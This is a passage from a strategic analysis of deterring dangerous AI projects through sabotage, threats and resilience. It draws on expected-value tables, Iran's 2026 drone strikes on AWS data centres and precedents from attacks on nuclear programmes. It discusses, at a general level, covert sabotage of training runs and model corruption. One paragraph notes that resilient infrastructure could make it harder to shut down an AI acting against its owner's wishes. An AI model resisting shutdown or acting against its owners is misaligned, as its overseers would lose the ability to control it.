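Better security would not always make a physical attack more likely, because a government willing to risk a cyberattack might still be unwilling to risk a war. Suppose a rival would use a cyberattack in 60% of crises, but would turn to missiles in only 10% if hacking were impossible. Cyber defence would then prevent most attacks but make the remaining ones much worse. It would increase the expected harm if an exchange of missiles were more than six times as harmful as a cyberattack. The fear that very strong cyber defence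 would leave missiles as the only effective option is therefore a serious objection only if the rival is desperate enough to use them.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers protect their systems against terrorists and other criminals but not against superpowers. This works fairly well for physical security, since fences and guards can keep out an armed gang but do nothing to stop a missile. It is harder to do in software, because a flaw that an American developer leaves open to Chinese hackers is also open to Russian ones and to any criminal group that finds it. As AI improves, criminals will be able to carry out attacks that once required a large intelligence service, and defences strong enough to stop them may also keep out some states.

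The compromise therefore tends to leave data centres open to the wrong kind of attack. A data centre with good software security and ordinary walls is hard to sabotage quietly but easy to bomb. MAIM would be safer if the reverse were true, because a rival could then interrupt the computing without killing anyone or destroying buildings.

Deliberate vulnerability would reassure a rival only if the rival expected it to last. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that vulnerability to punishment can reassure others only if they believe they could impose costs severe enough to prevent bad behaviour. A leader that promised to leave a way in could close it a week before starting a recursion. Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. A rival might therefore be more alarmed by one well-guarded building than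 reassured by ten exposed ones.

Private companies own most of the leading American AI projects, and they lose money when their systems fail. If the government asked them to stay vulnerable to sabotage, they would bear a risk that their customers, insurers and investors want them to reduce. The government might have to compensate them, or ban certain protections and then defend the ban to voters after the first serious attack.

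### Seeking stability through resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend almost the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. Inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

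This approach would discourage attacks because a resilient AI industry would make sabotage less likely to succeed, and better defences against AI-enabled weapons would make a rival's lead less frightening. Suppose a state expects to lose 10 if its rival gets ahead and 4 from attacking the rival's project. If a successful attack would prevent the whole loss of 10, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 40%. In the earlier example, ten independent sites would reduce that chance to about 35%. If the state could also defend itself well enough to lose only 5 by falling behind, it would need a chance of success above 80%.

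The political scientist James Fearon, whose chapter also appears in Kreps and colleagues, partly supports the last part of the calculation. Like Delaney, he doubts that even very advanced AI could give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal. He adds that the attack would be extremely complex, the attacker could not test it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI need not fear conquest and has much less reason to sabotage the leader.

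Mazarr's strategy of resilience and mutual restraint would also preserve the ability to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The strategy relies heavily on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give both countries time to respond to each new danger. If a recursion turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within a few months, the follower might have no time to build new defences, and the leader's resilience would make its project harder to stop.

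The period before the defences are ready could be the most dangerous. A rival that believed a lead in AI could be decisive would see its last chance to attack disappearing as the United States moved its chips and strengthened its sites. Building resilience into new data centres might be less alarming than a sudden effort to fortify one secret project. The United States could also encourage China to protect its own AI industry. This would make the offer of mutual safety more believable, but the United States would give up much of its ability to sabotage a Chinese project.

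Extra sites, independent power supplies and hidden copies of the weights would help an AI project survive a foreign attack. They would not prevent the developer from losing control of its AI, and they would make it harder to shut down a system that was acting against its owner's wishes. A government worried about losing control would want a reliable way to stop its own projects, and would have to keep rivals from finding and using it.

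## Physical strikes and the will to carry out the threat

A state may be able to destroy a rival's data centres and still decide not to. MAIM depends on the state being willing to attack before the rival gains a decisive lead, even if the attack could start a war. This decision is hardest for physical strikes, because they can do the most lasting damage to an AI project and are the most likely to provoke retaliation.

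### What the attacker has to weigh

A government considering a strike has to estimate how bad the rival's success would be, how likely that success is without an attack, and how likely an attack is to prevent it. It also has to consider the harm retaliation would do, including the possibility of nuclear war.

Suppose a state rates the harm from losing its independence at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. It sees a 50% chance that the rival's project will end its independence, and a 60% chance that a missile strike would prevent this. The strike then reduces the expected harm by 0.5 × 0.6 × 100, or 30. If the harm from ordinary retaliation would be 10, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 2%. The table shows several variations on this example.

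| Case | Expected loss avoided | Attack is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 | 2% |
| The state thinks the rival's success is 90% likely to end its independence | 54 | 4.4% |
| The state expects to catch up, and puts that danger at 10% | 6 | Never worthwhile |
| The state uses a cyberattack that works 20% of the time and brings retaliation costing 2 | 10 | 0.8% |
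| The state considers losing its independence as bad as nuclear war | 300 | 29% |

A state that expects to catch up should not attack even if it sees no risk of nuclear war, because conventional retaliation would do it more harm than the strike would prevent. A state that considers defeat as bad as nuclear war might accept a risk of nuclear war that would horrify other states. The cyberattack justifies less risk than the missile strike because it is less likely to work, though it is also less likely to start a war.

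A strike that only delays the rival may have to be repeated. If each strike carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, five strikes carry an almost 10% chance.

### Reasons to hold back and reasons to act

Fear of escalation is the main reason for restraint. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. He adds that the victim might see an attack on its AI infrastructure as more aggressive than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to its economy and armed forces. An attack would also endanger US-China trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

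The follower may also think that coming second is acceptable. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to put the technology to better use. They would then want to spy on American projects rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built.

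Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to defeat a well-protected nuclear arsenal, which gives the follower another reason to wait. If the leader later tried to use its AI to dictate terms, the follower could still threaten nuclear escalation, and it would not have to risk a war now to keep that option.

The case for action rests on survival. Delaney writes that most countries put their own sovereignty first, and that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests. An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it once the United States became dominant. One remedy he considers is to train American AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a model without this rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

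Delaney also points out that even a dominant United States might leave China alone. Subduing China could divert resources from a booming American economy, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy American cities. But Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to rely on American restraint before they knew what the United States would do. Russia might have even more reason to attack than China, because it has little chance of keeping up in AI.

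Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of an AI-enabled first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Threatening a risk of war

Leaders tend to discount a threat that the other side would regret carrying out. Suppose the United States warns that it will answer any strike on its data centres with all-out war. Once the strike has happened, a war would kill Americans without restoring the data centres. If China expects American leaders to see this, it may attack despite the warning.

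In this respect, a state's threat of sabotage is easier to believe, because carrying it out would stop or delay the project it fears. Mueller notes that some threats are in a state's own interest to carry out. But if a strike would probably lead to nuclear war, the threatening state would be choosing its own destruction, and its rival could reasonably suspect a bluff.

Schelling answered that a state can threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. He compared two hostile countries to climbers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip. In the same way, a government can take steps that might escalate to nuclear war, even though nobody would start one deliberately. If such a war would do 1,000 units of harm, a step with a 1% chance of causing one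 has an expected harm of 10 units, which a government might accept.

A strike on a data centre could escalate if, for example, the victim mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one or a commander retaliated without permission. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to increase such risks by speeding up warfare and leaving leaders less time to decide. They also worry that a state losing ground might let AI control the launch of its nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

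In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks an intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation wins. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. A state that would lose 100 by giving way should accept up to a 10% chance of war, while one that would lose 30 should accept only up to 3%. The first state can therefore win even if its armed forces are weaker.

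This could favour the follower in an AI race. China might be fighting for its survival, while the United States could give way and remain a great power. Delaney thinks a settlement that left both countries as great powers would meet most American objectives. But the United States would have more at stake if its leaders thought giving way would invite further attacks or let China take the lead. Each government might also overestimate its own resolve or underestimate the other's, and then neither would back down until the risk was far higher than they had intended.

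### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. On 1 March, drones directly hit two UAE data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone also landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

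Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The US military also used AWS, partly to run Anthropic's Claude for intelligence work, but it was not known whether the attacks disrupted this use.

Iran's aims on 1 March are uncertain. Iran's Fars news agency claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. But AWS reported only a nearby strike there, and Tom's Hardware wrote soon afterwards that it could not be sure Iran had aimed at AWS. Later attacks make an accident less likely. The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026) reported a disruption from drone activity on 23 March, and the last reported strike on AWS followed in early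 April.

The damage was worse than AWS first expected. In early March, the company warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It later expected repairs to take several months, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three data-hosting zones in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

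A few drones and missiles thus disabled some large computing sites for longer than the six months in Delaney's definition of successful sabotage. But after the first attack in Bahrain, AWS advised its customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did so before another strike made the whole Bahrain region unavailable in April. Most of the work was therefore interrupted for much less time than the buildings were out of use. An AI developer with a saved checkpoint could likewise move a training run if it had another site large enough.

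The war may also have prolonged the outage. Tom's Hardware noted that the fragile truce would make it risky to start repairs, and that a chip shortage could make replacement parts hard to get. A developer in a country at peace might recover faster, unless its rival threatened to strike again.

About a month after the first attacks, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate's $30 billion data centre in the UAE. Stargate is a programme led by OpenAI and its partners to build very large AI sites. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reported that Iran had not carried out this threat.

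Iran may have been bluffing, or it may have intended to attack until the truce gave it a reason to wait. It may also have feared American retaliation or doubted that its drones would get through. The case does not show whether threats against data centres work, because Iran hit Amazon's sites before it publicly named technology companies as targets, and nobody had asked Amazon to give up an AI project.

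### Why the Gulf is a poor guide to the United States and China

The attacks leave little doubt that data centres can be struck at short range. These facilities depend on cooling units and generators that often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, said that destroying some of the cooling units could take a whole site offline.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about the will to carry out a threat. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and its supreme leader was dead, so hitting a data centre added little to the retaliation it was suffering. The UAE and Bahrain also have no nuclear weapons. If China struck a data centre in Virginia in peacetime, it would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power.

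Distance would also make such a strike more dangerous. Iran could reach the Gulf with cheap drones, but most of the Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States carry nuclear warheads. American officers who saw a missile coming would not know whether its warhead was nuclear or whether it was aimed at a data centre or a city.

China could use saboteurs instead of missiles. Delaney suggests that it might secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up data centres. Fearon mentions that in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a physical attack on a nuclear power's territory need not lead to nuclear war. But the two countries were already at war, and Russia had been bombing Ukraine for years.

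The Gulf attacks are a better guide to what might happen in a war that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once such a war had started. Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important.

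Such attacks would not be deterrence of the kind MAIM describes, though. If China attacked American data centres because of a war over Taiwan, the United States could not have prevented the attack by holding back from an intelligence recursion.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM, because the attackers wanted to stop a dangerous technology. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce material for bombs. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to the bomb but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

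In 2007 Israel destroyed another suspected reactor, this one in Syria, and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, did not retaliate, and apparently never rebuilt it. Silence may have helped, because the Syrian government did not have to respond to a public humiliation.

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and military sites for 12 days, and the United States attacked three of the nuclear sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. Eight months later, the United States and Israel bombed Iran again, and this time Iran's retaliation damaged Amazon data centres.

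A delay of one or two years could decide a close AI race. But after the attacks of 1981 and 2025, the targeted countries hid more of their work or kept inspectors out. If an AI developer did the same, the attacker would find it harder to tell whether another strike was necessary.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, a much larger rival, and explored whether the Soviet Union would cooperate against it. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power less than many people feared.

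The United States held back from attacking in 1964 even though China could not yet strike the American mainland with nuclear weapons, so the risk of retaliation was far smaller than it would be in an AI race. A government that expected a rival's AI to end its country's independence would have a stronger motive to attack than American officials had. But those officials also could not accurately measure the danger they faced, and they chose to live with it.

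### What war games can add

Some of the evidence about willingness to carry out threats comes from war games, such as the AI exercises that Abecassis describes. Secret sabotage was common in those exercises, which suggests that people find hidden attacks easier to order than open ones.

Older war games also suggest restraint at the most dangerous step. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

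Players may also respond more mildly to attacks that kill nobody. In games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. A strike on a remote and nearly empty data centre might likewise bring a limited response. But a drone costs a tiny fraction of what a large data centre does, and losing a drone does not threaten a country's lead in AI.

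War games are better at revealing options and misunderstandings than at measuring probabilities, partly because the players do not live with the consequences. In games held in the United States, Americans often play the Chinese leaders. The samples are also small. If four out of five groups held back, the true rate of restraint among similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. There are also few historical cases to check the results against. Mueller expects that decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for even AGI to predict, partly because there is so little relevant data.

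### The target's counter-threat

The United States has long warned that it might answer a serious cyberattack with force. In its *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011), the Obama administration reserved the right to use all necessary means, including military ones. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration wrote that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Neither document specifies whether an attack on a private company's AI data centre would count.

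China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If American leaders believed this, they could attack a Chinese data centre with conventional weapons and expect no nuclear response. But China might still abandon the promise in a war, or mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States has never explained how it would respond to an attack on its AI companies, so adversaries may conclude that the risk of sabotage is acceptable. They want the government to write a detailed, mostly secret plan for its own agencies and a shorter, vaguer public statement for its rivals. The responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. When they wrote in 2026, no government office was responsible for preparing such a strategy.

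The experts consulted for the paper gave this strategy the highest average score for importance, 46.89, but sharing intelligence with AI companies scored almost as high, at 46.75. They also disagreed about this strategy more than they did about the average proposal.

The paper acknowledges that a public counter-threat could backfire. Naming AI companies as strategic assets might draw attention to their value and vulnerability. A rigid promise to retaliate could force the government to escalate when it would rather not, and breaking the promise would make its next one less credible. The victim might also know who had attacked but be unable to prove it publicly.

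Mueller's discussion of scale suggests that counter-threats would work best when an attacker needs a large attack to stop a project. He thinks some attacks are too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. But crippling the whole American AI industry would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. An attack that large would be hard to disown and would carry a serious risk of war, while one small enough to escape retaliation might not delay the United States for long. An attacker might avoid this problem if the dangerous project depended on a single large site that one strike could disable.

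### Delaney's three estimates

Delaney's estimates for the three steps in his argument give a rough idea of how these considerations might combine. He gives these reasons for them:

- China expects to be almost totally disempowered (about 70%). Delaney means by this that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. China's awareness of AI's importance is likely to grow, but its leaders may find speculation about such sudden dominance hard to take seriously.
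- China delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The strategic case for attacking seems strong, but starting such a campaign would be psychologically and institutionally difficult.
- The United States backs down (about 60%). A determined China could probably do real damage without using nuclear weapons, and the United States would want to avoid a major war.

Besides the overall probability of about 25%, these figures give the chance of each way the argument could fail.

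| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be almost totally disempowered | 30% |
| China expects this, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these numbers, China's sabotage causes the delay in 42% of cases, and the United States refuses to back down in two-fifths of those. A dangerous confrontation is therefore about two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM predicts.

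The total is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It rises from 25% to 39% if each is ten percentage points higher, and falls to 15% if each is ten points lower. Delaney might be too pessimistic if American leaders could back down without appearing to, which he suggests they might do by presenting a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns. China could also make backing down easier by limiting its own AI development. He might be too optimistic if American leaders refused to look weak, or assumed that China was bluffing because it had issued so many "final warnings" in the past without acting on them.

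Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. A firm American commitment to retaliate could therefore lower both the chance that China attacks and the chance that the United States backs down. If both fell from 60% to 40%, the overall probability would drop from 25% to about 11%. But the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down would still be about 17%, because attacks would be rarer but more likely to lead to a confrontation.

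## Why the rival must believe the threat

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes it could be carried out. A rival that trusts its own security will carry on with its project even if another state could disable its data centres within a week. It may also stop the project because it wrongly believes that a state has a way into them. The earlier threshold calculation likewise used the threatened government's own estimate of the chance of sabotage, which can be badly wrong.

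If the rival doesn't believe the threat, the state that made it can still attack, and a successful attack stops the project. But the attacker then loses its secret access and risks retaliation or war. Attacks alone could fulfill MAIM's prediction that no state will finish a bid for dominance, but the stability MAIM is meant to provide depends on the rival believing the threat, so that nobody has to attack.

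### Showing a cyberweapon without losing it

A state can test a nuclear missile in public without making it much less dangerous, because the rival still cannot stop it. But if the state reveals how it would break into a data centre, the rival can fix the flaw, and if it reveals nothing, the rival may see no reason to fear an attack.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay conclude in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that cyberattacks are more useful to carry out than to threaten, while the reverse is true of nuclear weapons. They were writing about a state that hacks into its rival's nuclear command system. In a crisis, both sides might stand firm, the intruder because it expects the rival's weapons to fail and the rival because it thinks they will work. The same could happen with an AI project. The owner would refuse to stop because it thought its data centre was safe, and the other state would refuse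 to back down because it knew the data centre was vulnerable.

The dilemma is less severe for a state with several ways into the rival's project. Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) argues that a state deciding whether to disclose a secret military capability should consider how well the rival could counter it and whether the state has others like it. In the table below, each way in has an independent 50% chance of working. The last column assumes that after the state reveals one, the rival searches its systems and has a 50% chance of closing each of the others.

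| Ways in | Chance that at least one works | After revealing one, if the rival closes only that one | After revealing one, if the rival also searches for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 58% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 87% |

A state that has eight ways into a rival's systems can reveal one to prove its threat and still be able to attack, while a state with only one would lose its whole capability by revealing it. The strongest hackers can therefore make the most believable threats. But the rival's AI may be good at searching for flaws, in which case the attacker would lose more with each disclosure.

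A state may not have to reveal anything if it already has a reputation for skilled hacking. American agencies helped build China's reputation when they published their findings about Volt Typhoon. Such a reputation shows that a state can probably get into many networks, but a rival may still think its best-guarded project is an exception.

### Signals that a bluffer would not send

Even a rival that knows it is vulnerable may doubt that the other state would attack. Talk alone does little to remove this doubt, because a state that is bluffing can make the same threats as one that is serious. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguishes two ways a state can make its signals convincing. It can sink costs by accepting a loss up front, whatever happens next, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer one only if it later backs down.

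Suppose a determined state would gain 30 if its rival stopped, and a bluffer would gain 10. If a state loses 15 by sending a signal, sending it is worthwhile for the determined state but not for the bluffer, so the rival can learn something about which kind it faces. With a public vow to attack, the state loses nothing if the rival gives in, but loses 40 in reputation if the rival carries on and the state does nothing. A bluffer that thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect to gain 5 and lose 20, so it would not make the vow. A determined state would attack if the rival carried on, so it would not lose that reputation.

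Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A government that has made it harder for itself to back down may fight when it would otherwise have given way. Sunk costs, such as billions spent on preparing cyberattacks, avoid that danger, but they will convince nobody if the rival cannot see the spending.

A state could try to make its threat of sabotage believable by demonstrating it on a lesser target. In 2007, American researchers in Idaho destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers, and a video of the test became public that year. A state could do the same to cooling equipment of the kind its rival uses, without attacking anyone. This would prove the equipment is vulnerable, but not that the state could reach the rival's equipment or would risk a war by attacking it. Disabling a minor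 data centre in the rival's country would be better evidence of both, though the rival might still think the state would not dare to attack an important one.

It is easier for the state to publish a doctrine saying that it regards an intelligence recursion as a threat to its survival and will act to stop one. This commits the state only if somebody would punish it for doing nothing. Voters might not care much about a broken promise to bomb a foreign research centre, and the government could always claim that the rival had not crossed the line. Suppose the rival starts out 30% sure that the state would attack. If every state that would attack publishes such a doctrine, and 80% of bluffers do too, publication raises the rival's confidence only to about 35%.

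A limited attack is much stronger evidence. If 60% of determined states would launch one but only 5% of bluffers would, an attack raises the rival's confidence that it faces a determined state from 30% to about 84%. An early attack could therefore be the kind of warning that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. But the rival has to notice the attack, work out its purpose and conclude that stopping its project would prevent the next one. It might instead see the attack as the start of a larger campaign and retaliate before the rest arrives.

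The state could also reveal its access privately, for example by showing the rival's officials an internal file that only an intruder could have obtained. The rival could then stop without public humiliation. American officials apparently sent Russia a similar message more publicly in June 2019, when the *New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed malware in the Russian power grid. Officials told the paper they had no national security concerns about the details it was publishing.

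Hints are easier to deny than files, but also easier to misunderstand. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China threatened the United States without publicly admitting anything. But they could also have mistaken a badly worded remark for a threat.

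A private warning can also fail because the rival distrusts the messenger. In October 1950, during the Korean War, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Many American officials dismissed this as a bluff, partly because they considered the ambassador unreliable. Chinese troops entered Korea later that month. China had moved them secretly, which helped them surprise the Americans but left little visible evidence to support the warning. A state that hid its access to a rival's data centres would likewise have little visible evidence to support its threat.

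### Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault

Covert sabotage can slow a project without deterring its owner. According to the *New York Times*, the makers of Stuxnet wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence for the broken centrifuges. Engineers who believed this would replace the parts or retrain the staff, and their government would not see the failures as foreign pressure to give up uranium enrichment.

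Training runs have so many ordinary faults that sabotage could easily be mistaken for one of them. Meta's run for Llama 3, described earlier, had about 54 unplanned stops a week. If they occurred at random, the weekly number would typically vary by about seven. A saboteur who caused five more a week would probably go unnoticed, but at 17 minutes each, those stops would delay the project by less than an hour and a half a week. Quietly corrupting the model could delay it by weeks. The owner would not know in either case that anyone wanted the project to stop.

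If engineers later discover one act of sabotage, they may start to suspect sabotage in every unexplained failure of the past year. If they blame the saboteur for accidents, its threat may look more powerful than it is, as it might after a false claim to have planted a backdoor, but the owner may also retaliate for an accident.

In *Covert Communication* (2017), Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that covert operations can send a rival believable messages, because its intelligence services often detect them even when the public does not. Such an operation costs money and risks exposure, so it can show resolve while leaving both governments free to deny it. This works for arms shipments and secret air patrols, which intelligence services know how to interpret, but less well for sabotage that makes a model slightly worse than its engineers expected.

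Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution. This is true when the aim is to stop a project, and fear of unknown saboteurs may also discourage large AI projects in general. But MAIM is supposed to deter particular projects, such as an intelligence recursion, and that requires the owner to connect the sabotage with what it was doing. If the owner blames criminals, it will improve its security and continue the project.

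A saboteur could leave an anonymous note that connects the sabotage to a demand without revealing who sent it. The owner would then have to decide whether the note came from a major power, a competitor or a prankster. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that coercion requires a clear, credible threat and some reassurance, both of which are hard to provide through secret operations. They think cyberattacks coerce better when combined with a state's other forms of power.

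The saboteur might therefore do best to tell the rival's government privately what it did and keep denying it in public. This would still attribute the sabotage, without public proof, so the rival would know whom to negotiate with. Neither government would have to explain itself to its voters or allies.

### What the rival's leaders believe about AI

A government that doubts superintelligence is possible will also doubt that anyone would start a war to prevent it. If Chinese leaders warned Washington that they would sabotage an American intelligence recursion, an American president who thought of AI as a profitable industry might take this as a trade threat or an excuse for industrial sabotage. The Chinese leaders could be serious and well prepared and still fail to convince him.

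Leaders' views can change quickly. In September 2026, Donald Trump said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece critical of him. Ten weeks later he said superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A threat that sounded absurd to him in September might have sounded plausible in November, even if Chinese capabilities had not changed.

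A rival may also doubt a threat if the state making it seems unsure that falling behind in AI would be disastrous. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the AI competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. American intelligence agencies that read the same reports would have reason to doubt a Chinese threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such arguments that many American security analysts already understand what is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them.

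This is a good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that a president would order it, since governments prepare for many wars they never intend to fight. But analysts who advise the threatened government can help the threat succeed. If they take superintelligence seriously, they can explain to their leaders why the other side might too.

Private companies make the threat harder to deliver. The government that receives a warning may not know how far its own companies have automated their research, and it may lack the legal power to stop them. A company hit by a warning attack might repair the damage without telling anyone, for fear of alarming investors, and the officials the warning was meant for would never learn of it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their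 major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Foreign governments may also misunderstand who controls an AI company's decisions. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research by Xiao (2025), which found that Chinese military researchers studying AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human, consistently saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If the Chinese government sees companies this way, it could mistake one developer's decision to ignore a warning for defiance by the US government, and escalate against a government that had been trying to comply.

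Threats that came to nothing in the past may lead a rival to dismiss the next one. By one count, China issued more than 900 warnings over American patrols near Taiwan between 1958 and 1964, without going to war over any of them. Yet it had carried out its 1950 warning that it would intervene in Korea. An American official who judged a Chinese threat against AI projects only by this record could find reasons to believe it or to dismiss it.

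In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He concluded that leaders judged threats mainly by the opponent's current power and interests, and relied less on its record than people assume. This is encouraging for MAIM, because a state with a long record of empty warnings could still be believed if it plainly had the means to sabotage a project and a great deal to lose if the project succeeded. But a rival would find that state's power and interests unusually hard to judge, because the power may consist of secret access and the interest depends on what superintelligence could do.

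### The promise to spare a rival that stops

Suppose a finished project is worth 1 to a state and would cost another 0.1 to complete. If the state stops short of the red line, it can keep ordinary AI work worth 0.3. With a 70% chance that sabotage would destroy everything, carrying on is worth 0.2 on average, so the state should stop if it trusts the other side to leave its ordinary work alone. But if it sees a 60% chance of sabotage even after stopping, the ordinary work is worth only 0.12 on average, and the state should carry on even though the threat is just as believable as before.

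Libya is a common example of what can happen to a state that gives up a dangerous programme. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to abandon his nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, NATO aircraft attacked his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The NATO campaign had other causes, but North Korea has cited the case as a reason to keep its own weapons. An AI developer's government might similarly wonder what would protect it once it had fallen behind.

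The other state might also want to disable data centres that have stopped forbidden research, to help its own companies, and it could blame a hacker or a fault. The secret access that makes its threat believable therefore makes its promise to leave those data centres alone harder to believe. If the state revealed enough of that access for the rival to close it, the promise would become more convincing, but the threat would become weaker.

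The rival must also believe that the threatening state is not racing. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth contrasts two games as possible models of the AI race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust alone does not help. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing, while one who defects gets a rabbit. Both do best by cooperating, provided each expects the other to cooperate.

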